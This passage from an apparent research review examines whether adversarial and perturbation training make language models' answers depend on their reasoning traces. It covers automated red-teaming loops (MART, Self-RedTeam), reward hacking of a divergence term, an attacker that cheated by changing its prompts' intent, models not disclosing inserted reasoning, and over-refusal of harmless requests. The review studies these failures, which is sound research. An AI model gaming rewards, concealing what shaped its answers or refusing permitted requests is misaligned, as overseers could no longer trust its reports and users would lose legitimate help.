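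The researchers traced part of this effect to an internal signal in Llama 3.1 70B that tracks how unlikely the latest token was. When they strengthened the signal, the model became less certain about what to write next. An unexpected edit could therefore make a model's answer less certain even if the model hasn't followed the edited argument.

CSR's loss would reward that. In the pen-shop example, suppose the edit only makes the model less confident. It now gives 14 a probability of 0.60, 12 a probability of 0.20, and all other answers a combined 0.20. Its sensitivity is then 0.226, about 13 times that of model A, although 14 is still its most probable answer and it shows no sign of having followed the corrupted step. Training could strengthen this reaction until the most probable answer changes too.

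Models rarely say that their text has been changed. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 models by replacing every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. In all 19, the tokens after a replacement were less predictable than those in an undisturbed answer. The share of replies that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, but fewer than 0.1% stated that someone had substituted a word. When models explained the odd word, they usually blamed a typo, a joke of their own or the user. The benchmark edited answers, not reasoning traces, and many replies became incoherent, which would make their tokens less predictable anyway.

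Reasoning models are also poor at detecting edits to their traces, at least without training. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they gave to four large open-weight models and asked the models whether each trace had been changed. Accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace. When the models weren't warned that a trace might have been changed, they did no better than chance.

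Detection depended heavily on the type of edit. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They located a paraphrased or deleted step only a few per cent of the time. In a separate test, Napa and colleagues inserted a step that was on topic but didn't follow from the ones before it, and detection fell well below chance. The models apparently noticed text that looked out of place but hardly noticed breaks in the logic. If training improved what they can already do, it would produce a model that spots out-of-place text without following the logic.

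Stronger models detect planted reasoning more often, partly from cues unrelated to the argument. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and planted reasoning that favoured the option a model normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of these insertions with no false alarms, and 95% with the most helpful prompt. Rewriting the planted text in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual preference. In a separate experiment on longer transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing them changed the results substantially.

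Asking a responder why its answer changed wouldn't establish whether it used the reasoning, either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning into models' traces. When the models' answers changed, they failed to mention the inserted reasoning in more than 90% of the most extreme cases.

None of these experiments rewarded a model for reacting to edits, and Napa and colleagues name further training as an open question. Paired training would reward such reactions, whether or not its designers meant it to. The closest evidence from a trained responder comes from the CSR model, which often reacted to edits that shouldn't have mattered. GASP is probably less exposed to stylistic cues because the same model writes both the original text and the corruption, but the instruction to write something misleading may add other cues to the text.

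### Inflating the divergence

A method for questions about pictures shows what can happen when training pushes two distributions apart too hard. In Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, a model looks at a picture and writes a response. The program then hides a random 60% of the picture and calculates how probable the same response would have been. With $I$ for the picture, $I_{\text{mask}}$ for the masked version and $o$ for the response, training maximises

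$$J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(o \mid q, I)\,\big\|\,\pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards responses that depend on the picture. If a reasoning trace replaced the picture, this would be much like CSR without the editor or the validity check.

The method works at moderate weights. With $\gamma$ at 0.02, the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 47.9% to 49.9%, but at 0.04 it fell to 34.4%. Without an added safeguard, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02 and began writing words unrelated to the question in the middle of its reasoning. The researchers describe this as hacking of the divergence term.

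The term rewards responses that would be much less probable without the full picture. A model can earn this reward by looking more carefully or by becoming erratic when part of the picture is missing, since nobody grades its behaviour in that case. This may be why entropy under the masked picture rose during the collapse. Entropy under the intact picture rose too, presumably because the same weights handle both. However, the paper reports that the divergence term fell sharply during the collapse, which is odd if the model was inflating it, unless the researchers plotted it as a loss with the sign reversed.

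The paper's fix penalises high entropy under both the original and the masked picture. This prevented the collapse in the 7-billion-parameter model and raised average accuracy to 61.7%, from 58.8% with ordinary training. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model also prevented the collapse, but average accuracy reached only 60.4%. Penalising entropy under the masked picture alone only delayed the collapse, and even the double penalty failed at a weight of 0.04. The double penalty stabilises training but doesn't measure whether the response uses the relevant part of the picture.

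Complete masking led to a faster collapse and smaller gains than partial masking. Wang and colleagues explain that a fully black picture teaches the model to attend to the picture regardless of its content. Replacing a whole trace with dots during training could have the same drawback, since a responder would only need to detect that a trace was there.

Nobody seems to have reported this kind of collapse with reasoning traces. CSR's decline at high weights resembles the start of the same problem, but Akter and colleagues don't describe any unrelated text. Because CSR's editor gains from a larger divergence, CSR might reach the unstable range sooner than a system with random masks.

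### Making the attack weaker

In adversarial training, a model can also improve its score by making the opponent worse. The classic example is from image recognition: Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. An attacker changes every pixel $x$ of an image slightly to make a classifier fail. The quickest method calculates the slope of the classifier's loss $L$ once and takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases it:

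$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Developers then train the classifier on the altered images. The loss can fall because the classifier has become robust, or because the loss surface has become so sharply curved around each image that the slope no longer points towards a damaging change. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training had weakened the one-step attack on large networks. Against an ordinary network, the one-step attack produced 19% as much loss as a stronger attack that takes many steps, but against the adversarially trained version it produced only 7% as much. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of images when the attacker used the network's own gradient, and 36.3% when the attacker calculated the changes on a different, undefended network. Undefended networks also found it easier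 to classify images attacked through the trained network, so the attack had become weaker in general and the trained network hadn't just learnt to resist it.

Their remedy was to include attacks calculated on other, fixed networks, since the classifier can't weaken those. They also discussed learning the attacks with a generator, as in a GAN, but warned that the generator's strength would need careful tuning to avoid a similar failure.

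Researchers have since developed standard tests for gradient masking, but it still occurs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective but later fails. Two existing tests would have exposed the problem in the defence the paper examines.

The mechanism doesn't carry over directly to reasoning traces, because a perturbation generator writes whole edits and doesn't follow the responder's gradient. Something similar could still happen in two ways. If one model plays both roles, as in GASP, updates that help the responder could weaken the generator. And if the responder writes the traces that the generator edits, it could learn to make them hard to damage, for instance by repeating every result.

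These are inferences, and the evidence from GASP is mostly against the first one. GASP's responder did well on corruptions written by GPT-5, which GASP's training couldn't have weakened. This is the same kind of check as attacking a classifier with examples made using another network.

### Hiding from one adversary

An adversary may also fail because the model has learnt to evade that particular adversary. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to turn a tweet into a list of numbers and predict its sentiment from them. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the tweeter's race from the same numbers, using race labels inferred from dialect and location. They also trained the first network to make the adversary fail, so that sentiment predictions wouldn't depend on race.

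The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing, so the method seemed to work. The researchers then froze the first network and trained a new adversary with the same architecture on the same data, which reached 56.0%. In three other combinations of task and attribute, a new adversary scored between 57.3% and 63.1%, even though the original adversary had again scored close to 50%.

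| Main task and hidden attribute | New adversary, no adversarial training | New adversary, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Training had removed some of the information about race but very little about gender. The new adversaries probably recovered more than the original one because the original had to learn against a network that kept changing, while a new one could train against a fixed network for as long as it needed. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because new adversaries could also recover the attributes from the training tweets.

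Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the original adversary. Making it larger helped only in some settings. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once lowered the new adversary's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network failed to learn the main task.

These are small networks from 2018, but the problem is serious for perturbation training. The adversary is expected to perform at chance at the equilibrium of such a game, yet here a good deal of information remained even when it did. Similarly, when a generator can no longer fool the responder, the responder may only have adapted to that generator. The errors that Juneja and colleagues' judge missed suggest that this happens with reasoning steps too. But the evaluations of CSR, GASP and SPC described earlier didn't train a new generator against the finished responder, so nobody knows how large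 the gap is for them.

### Improving for another reason

Perturbation training can also improve a model in ways unrelated to its reasoning. An older example involves models that answer questions about pictures. These models often guess from the question alone, for example by naming the most common sport in the training data. Two methods, HINT and SCR, tried to prevent this by training models to be more sensitive to the parts of a picture that people had marked as relevant. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points on a test set in which the common answers differ from those in training.

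Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong parts of the picture:

| Parts of the picture the model learnt to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Parts people marked as relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Parts people marked as irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random parts, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
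| Random parts, new in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Accuracy did not depend on where the model learnt to look. The researchers suggest that the extra objective interfered with learning the training data, so the model forgot which answers were common there. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. On an ordinary test set, where guessing common answers still helps, the methods lowered the model's accuracy. A much simpler objective, which pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% without using any information about the pictures.

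By Shrestha and colleagues' measure, models trained with the relevant markings based their answers on relevant parts more often than the other versions did. Even so, about 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's depended most on a part outside the three most relevant ones.

Newer methods have somewhat better evidence. Wang and colleagues' masking method produced its largest gains on questions that can't be answered without the picture, and it reduced errors in reading pictures by about 30% in a manual review. But hiding random patches worked better than hiding the most prominent objects, so it isn't entirely clear which part of the training produces the gain.

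FRIT's accuracy gains raise the same doubt for reasoning traces. The closest equivalent to Shrestha and colleagues' experiment would be to reward a responder for reacting to edits that leave the reasoning intact. CSR's run with a crude verifier came close to this by accident, but nobody seems to have trained a responder entirely on such edits.

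## What many rounds of adversarial data and red teaming have produced

The perturbation systems described so far either ran for only a few rounds or faced few tests against outside opponents. There is more experience in related fields, where people have written examples to fool language models for up to 20 rounds, and where, since 2023, researchers have trained language models to attack other models, or themselves, to make the attacked models safer. For each of these loops, it matters whether the gains carried over to new attackers and data, and whether later rounds undid earlier gains.

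### Human writers against updated models

In natural language inference, a model reads a passage and a sentence, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models scored well on the older datasets partly by learning surface patterns in the hypotheses. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, therefore paid people to write hypotheses that the best models of the time got wrong. They ran three rounds, each with four steps:

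1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but should mislead the model.
2. If the model answers correctly, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. Two or three other people check the label of every example that fooled the model.
4. The researchers train a new model on the older datasets and everything collected so far.

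The share of examples that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. In the third round, which added news, fiction and other kinds of text, it was 8.6% overall but 6.9% on Wikipedia passages like those in the earlier rounds. Part of the first drop came from replacing BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round.

The researchers also set aside a test from each round, containing only examples that had fooled that round's model. RoBERTa's accuracy on these tests, and on the older SNLI test, depended on which rounds it had trained on:

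| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets only | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% |
| Plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |

Accuracy on the round 1 test rose with every later round, and accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, as expected when each new model trains on all the data together. But training on one round didn't prepare the model for the next. This is partly because the writers in rounds 2 and 3 chose examples that RoBERTa got wrong. BERT wasn't their target, yet after training on the first two rounds it scored only 33.4% on the round 3 test, about what guessing would give.

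Another experiment by Nie and colleagues is close to a test of dependence. They trained RoBERTa on the same data but gave it only the hypotheses, without the passages. It scored 46.3% on the round 2 test and 42.8% on the round 3 test, within three points of the model trained with passages. The passages helped much only on the round 1 test (73.8% with them, 49.7% without). The researchers take this to mean that the later tests are very hard. But a hypothesis-only model trained only on older data scored no better than chance on these tests, so the model trained on adversarial data must have learned something about how the writers phrase their hypotheses. Most of the improvement on the later tests could therefore have come without any use of the passage. Similarly, a responder could get better at handling corrupted traces by learning how its generator writes.

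Some gains carried over to tests from other sources. Accuracy on a numerical reasoning test rose from 62.1% to 80.6% with the adversarial data, while accuracy on tests of negation and word overlap changed by less than a point. Numbers had been one of the writers' most common ways to fool the model in the first two rounds, appearing in 38% and 32% of the examples an expert classified. The model seems to have improved most on a weakness the writers had exploited.

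### Adversarial and ordinary data compared

Nie and colleagues didn't have people write about the same passages without a model to fool, so their study can't show what difference the model made. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 paid workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model called ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All the workers wrote about the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The researchers then trained models on sets with equal numbers of questions per passage.

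Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions. On an earlier set of questions written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On 12 datasets from other sources, most of them not adversarial, training on adversarial questions usually did harm, and BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on nine of the 12. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT got 35.1% right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on adversarial ones.

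One likely reason is that trying to fool BERT narrowed what people asked about. A sample of the ordinary questions contained 148 that began with "when", while a sample of the same size from the questions that fooled BERT contained 50. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus for fooling it learnt to ask about something else. Training on only the successful attacks also worked less well than training on a random selection of the same writers' questions, which included failed attacks. The Critic-Discernment Game likewise trains its misleading critic only on successful critiques.

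Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, compared with the single round that Kaushik and colleagues tested. To make that affordable, they used only ten paragraphs and asked only whether a paragraph supports a hypothesis. In each round, three groups of writers produced 550 hypotheses each. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers tested the resulting models on about 1,000 hypotheses written by experts who weren't trying to fool any model.

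For the first four rounds, the ordinary data produced the best model. Its accuracy then levelled off, while models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data written against the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. People scored 93.2%. SPC and the Critic-Discernment Game both stopped after two rounds, and at two rounds in this study ordinary data was still ahead. The rounds differ too much in size for a direct comparison, but short runs may well understate what an adversary can add.

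When the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on each of the three datasets, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with data written against the updated one. Slightly more than half of the improvement over ordinary data therefore came from writing the data against a model at all, and the rest came from updating that model.

The gains didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two established datasets about other texts, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. Wallace and colleagues used a small set of paragraphs as a small-scale version of a much larger project, in which the adversarial examples would cover many texts. The small set may represent that project well, but the experiment shows only that 20 rounds improved the model on new questions about the same paragraphs. For a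 responder, the comparable result would be better handling of new errors in familiar kinds of problem.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out what such a loop can guarantee. In their model, people find all the current classifier's mistakes in every round. The next classifier trains on a mixture, in equal parts, of the original data and each earlier classifier's mistakes. Training always gives an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the mixture. The final answer is a majority vote of all the classifiers.

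Three rounds bring a large improvement. Suppose the original data represent all the inputs of interest:

- The first classifier is wrong on at most $\varepsilon$ of the inputs.
- The second trains on a mixture that is half original data and half the first classifier's mistakes. Its error on the whole mixture is at most $\varepsilon$, so it can be wrong on at most $2\varepsilon$ of either half. Both classifiers are therefore wrong together on at most $\varepsilon \times 2\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon^2$ of the inputs.
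- The third trains on three equal parts and can be wrong on at most $3\varepsilon$ of each. It shares at most $3\varepsilon^2$ with the first classifier and $2\varepsilon \times 3\varepsilon = 6\varepsilon^2$ with the second.

The vote of three fails only where at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most

$$2\varepsilon^2 + 3\varepsilon^2 + 6\varepsilon^2 = 11\varepsilon^2$$

If each classifier can reach 5% error, the vote's error is at most 2.75%.

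More rounds may not help, because each earlier round becomes a smaller part of the mixture. With 20 equal parts, a classifier could get one part entirely wrong and still have only 5% error overall. Shirali and colleagues use this tolerance to construct a sequence of classifiers that stops improving. Each early classifier makes some new mistakes and repeats the same small core of old ones. The core makes up at most $\varepsilon/2$ of any classifier's mistakes, so training never has to correct it, and the majority vote gets it wrong. The researchers prove that no number of rounds or choice of weights can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon^2/8$.

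This is a worst case. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the floor is about 0.03%, far below the 2.75% that three rounds guarantee, so later rounds could still help a lot in practice. The 20 rounds that Wallace and colleagues ran don't contradict the theory, because it assumes that people find every mistake, while their writers found a few hundred examples per round.

The researchers simulated the loop with small networks, 100 times on small photographs and 50 times on SNLI, to see whether stalling happens without a contrived sequence. They kept only examples that an earlier network had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error levelled off above zero on both datasets. On the photographs, the error of the vote in round 4 was a weak predictor of the error in round 25, with a correlation of 0.18. A better predictor, with a correlation of 0.46, was a measure of whether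 the early networks kept making the same mistakes as the majority.

Label errors make the problem worse. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs have random labels, no classifier can learn those labels, so the inputs keep turning up as mistakes and eventually make up a substantial part of the data. In perturbation training, these mislabeled inputs correspond to edits that the validity check wrongly accepts.

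Shirali and colleagues also propose a design that repeats the three-round process three times, each time adding the mistakes of the earlier votes. Its error is of order $\varepsilon^3$, but it takes nine rounds of data collection. Both guarantees apply to a vote over saved classifiers, not to the last classifier alone. A developer who wanted the benefit for a responder would have to keep the responder's earlier versions and let them vote, which multiplies the compute needed for every answer.

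### Four rounds of automatic red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a model to find harmful behaviour before others do. Developers have mostly relied on people to do this, which is slow and expensive. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the people with a second language model. Both models started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the attacker was first trained on about 1,700 handwritten prompts. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to its earlier successes, the target responded, and two reward models scored the responses for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe responses, and the target on its own responses that scored well on both measures.

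The table shows how often the target's responses were unsafe, according to the safety reward model:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same handwritten collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts from an outside dataset (Anthropic) | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

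Most of the improvement carried over to the outside prompts, although neither test set adapted to the target. The attacker kept up with the target for two rounds and then fell behind. In round 4, its success rate halved, but the rate on the outside prompts fell by only 0.4 points, within sampling error. The final round therefore mainly taught the target to resist its own attacker. The researchers stopped there because the attacker found too few failures to train on, and they suggest that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop. The last row pairs each target with that round's attacker, so it can't show whether the final target would still resist the attacks from round 1.

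The safety reward model also selected the training data, so its scores may overstate the improvement. By those scores, unsafe responses to the held-out prompts fell by 85%, while by human ratings they fell by 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The same human raters judged 4.2% of responses unsafe for Llama 2-Chat, which had gone through extensive manual red teaming. Helpfulness on the researchers' own harmless prompts was 3% to 4% lower after round 4 than after round 1, and it barely changed on an outside set.

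Ge and colleagues also tried attackers that didn't learn. Prompting a fixed model for attacks gave the lowest attack success and the smallest safety gain. Attacks from an automated search worked best in the first round, but lost much of their effect after one round of training. They had an unusual form that the target could easily recognise, and training on them improved safety against naturally written prompts only modestly. The target learnt to recognise the attacks' form without getting much better at judging their content, which is also the danger with edit artefacts.

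### Self-play against outside attackers

Self-RedTeam trains one model continuously as both attacker and defender, instead of in a few large rounds. Liu and colleagues compared this self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The defender-only model soon resisted nearly all of its training attacks, but it did worse than the self-play model on most outside tests. On one demanding set of disguised harmful requests, the original Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful responses 74.2% of the time, the defender-only model 50.5% and the self-play model 37.2%. Both trained versions had also practiced on ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities. Self-play helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an adapting attacker, because self-play also produced new prompts throughout training and used about 50% more training examples.

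Three automated attackers from outside the loop, which adapt to the model they are attacking, provide a harder test. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after self-play:

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

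All nine rates fell, which partly supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the defender learnt general patterns of defence. But the protection was greater against an attacker that resembled the one in training, which had just one message per game. PAIR, which also works through a single message, lost between 39% and 51% of its success. X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over a conversation, still succeeded in most cases, and its success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model fell by only eight percentage points. Similarly, in the randomised study, training on adversarial questions helped mainly on other adversarial questions.

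An attacker trained against a fixed defender produced much less varied attacks than one trained with self-play. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 kinds, 86.3% of those from the attacker facing a fixed defender were of one kind, while no kind made up more than 30% with self-play. The attacker facing a fixed defender also began to cheat, and only about 60% of its rewritten prompts kept the harmful or harmless intent of the originals. In perturbation training, a generator without a strict validity check could cheat in a similar way, by changing what the correct answer is.

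Self-play includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the defender loses reward for refusing them, because otherwise it could look perfectly safe by refusing everything. This mostly worked. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 95.6% before training and 96.3% after. On disguised harmless requests, its compliance rate fell from 99.2% to 96.9%. The drop on the same kind of request was larger for a Llama model whose safety training had been removed beforehand, from 99.2% to 80.6% after self-play.

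### Successors in 2026

More recent systems set up the attacker and defender differently, often to stop the attacker from falling behind. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use a separate model for each role because they argue that training one set of weights on opposed goals produces conflicting updates. An ordinary chat model often refused to write attacks, so they first trained the attacker on worked examples of 20 attack styles. They then alternate between the two models, training one while the other stays fixed. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them. They report that the defender resisted attacks better without becoming less helpful, and that the attacker combined the 20 styles in ways the examples didn't contain.

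*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker on a graded series of tasks beforehand to keep the defender from dominating. The same problem occurred in MART and SPC, so it evidently isn't specific to one design.

*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and the defender, so that it better distinguishes unsafe responses from simple refusals and useful guidance. The attacker became 20% to 50% more effective while its attacks stayed varied, and the defender's safety scores improved by 10% to 30%. The trained judge is the counterpart of a learned validity check. It could adapt to new kinds of attack, but if it consistently misjudges some responses, both the attacker and the defender will train on those errors.

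Wen and colleagues also prove a safety theorem that they consider stronger than the one for Self-RedTeam. Both theorems assume that a refusal never earns a negative reward. The new one uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never writes. The conclusion that the defender is always safe follows almost immediately from this definition. But the defender trains only on prompts that its attacker writes, so nothing in training pushes it towards the best response to any others. An outside attacker would use those other prompts, and experiments have to test whether a defender handles them well.

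### Why a refusal says little about reasoning

These results show that language models can gain from long co-training, and that part of the gain carries over to attackers they weren't trained against. But the results are weak evidence about whether such training would make answers depend on a reasoning trace. To refuse correctly, a model only has to recognise that a request is harmful, and the same refusal fits every harmful request. A responder with a corrupted trace has to find the faulty step and work out what follows from it. In the pen-shop problem, a responder could notice that something is wrong with the trace and still not know that the answer is 14.

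A model can also score well on harmful requests without telling them apart from harmless ones. Another safety method that Liu and colleagues tested removed nearly all harmful responses from a Llama model, but it also cut the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Tests with harmless requests expose this failure, but a model could pass both kinds of test by classifying requests accurately, with no reasoning between the request and the response.

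Self-RedTeam's defender writes a hidden trace before it responds, but the judge never sees it, and the reward covers only its format. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that writes no trace. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, that version gave harmful responses to 4.7% and 30.8% of requests on two tests of disguised attacks, compared with 5.4% and 27.2% for the version with a trace. The defence evidently didn't need written reasoning. Wen and colleagues don't require their defender to write a trace, because enforcing the format reduced its general ability.

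Some evidence suggests that the hidden reasoning does help. Llama models trained without a trace refused far more harmless requests. One complied with only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method. Liu and colleagues credit the hidden reasoning with allowing finer distinctions. However, the full method also included training on ordinary conversations, among them 15,000 harmless prompts with helpful responses, which would discourage unnecessary refusals by itself.

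The scoring can further encourage refusal. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one model in both roles and replays past experience. An outside judge rates each response to a harmful request from 1 to 5. A plain refusal can earn the best rating, so the defender gains nothing by giving a more considered response to those requests.

Both safety theorems rely on refusal as an easy fallback, which GASP's responder lacks. If it could answer "Don't know" for a reward of zero and were penalised for wrong answers, the same argument would show that a responder at equilibrium does at least as well on average as it would by abstaining. But it could do that by always abstaining, or by ignoring the trace and solving the problem from the question.

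## Tests that separate dependence from exploitation

A responder that scores high against its own generator can handle that generator, but its answers may not follow from the trace. Six further tests give better evidence, but a responder could pass any one of them without using its reasoning, so the results have to be read together. Most of the tests check whether an answer changes, so the first step is to work out what an unchanged answer means.

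### What an unchanged answer means

If a corrupted trace leaves the answer unchanged, the responder may have ignored the trace or detected and corrected the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to measure how often each happens in models without perturbation training. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Another language model classified 27.8% of the 21,238 continuations as following the error to a wrong answer, 26.9% as detecting and correcting it, and 45.3% as silently bypassing it.

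The 27% rate of self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Under four versions of them, the share of recoveries that counted as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4%, but their joint labels matched the judge's original labels only 76.0% of the time, mostly because they labelled as bypass what the judge had labelled as self-correction. The version that best matched the human labels was the one that gave 89%, which would make self-correction at most about 8% of all continuations. Whether the model followed the error is much clearer, since the two people agreed on that in every case.

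A model can also react to an error without mentioning it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, with and without an edit. One edited solution states that 40 − 7 is 89. Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and continued with 33. Mistral Large proposed to "carefully review the partial solution", then used 33 without identifying the error. It continued the unedited solution without proposing a review, so comparing the two continuations reveals a reaction that isn't visible in the final answer.

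If the tester takes the answer immediately after the edit, the model can't repair the reasoning in writing, but it could still do so internally. It helps more to design each edit so that following it leads to a known wrong answer. The tester can then report how often the responder gives the original answer, the answer implied by the edit, or something else. In the pen-shop problem with 18 changed to 16, the original answer is 14 and the edit implies 12. This resolves the ambiguity of changed answers, and the test with unsolved problems, described below, reduces the ambiguity of unchanged ones.

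### One model, three procedures

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid the judge altogether. They corrupt one step, delete the later ones and read the model's raw scores for the possible answers. Let $D$ be the lead of the correct answer over the strongest wrong one, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. Their measure is the percentage of that lead that disappears:

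$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the result is −50, which means the broken trace made the correct answer more likely.

All three studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, with very different results:

| Study | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu | Change a number or operator in the model's own trace, then let it continue | 12% of answers become wrong |
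| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Put a false result in a supplied solution, then let the model continue | Accuracy falls from 96% to 61% |
| Ye and colleagues | Corrupt a step, delete the rest and read the scores immediately | The correct answer loses 97% of its lead |

The figures use different units, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Part of the gap comes from whether the model can continue writing. Ye and colleagues' procedure also removes the steps after the error, so it mixes the effect of a false step with the effect of missing steps. A third run, with the reasoning cut at the same place but not corrupted, would separate the two effects.

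The position of the edit also matters, but the studies differ on which positions have the most influence. Ye and colleagues place the strongest influence at 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, although their table shows it anywhere from 62% to 100%. They suggest that developers could cut what comes after that point. When Jia and Mu let Gemma continue after an edit, early edits did more damage. The model followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those placed at three quarters, partly because an early error has more steps left to affect. A test that uses only late edits could therefore pass a responder that relies only on the end of its trace.

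### Why difficulty has to be matched

Jia and Mu's main finding is that the trace matters more when the task is harder for the model. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU is the broad test of academic knowledge mentioned earlier:

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy without edits | Errors it followed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% |

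The GSM8K edits changed numbers and operators while the others changed wording, so the researchers also tried each kind of edit on the other tasks. Of the variation that their statistical model explains, they attribute 98.8% to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. The multistep arithmetic problems in BBH are an important exception. Gemma followed 64.5% of the changed numbers there but only 18.6% of the changes in wording, which suggests that an edit shows little unless it changes something the task uses.

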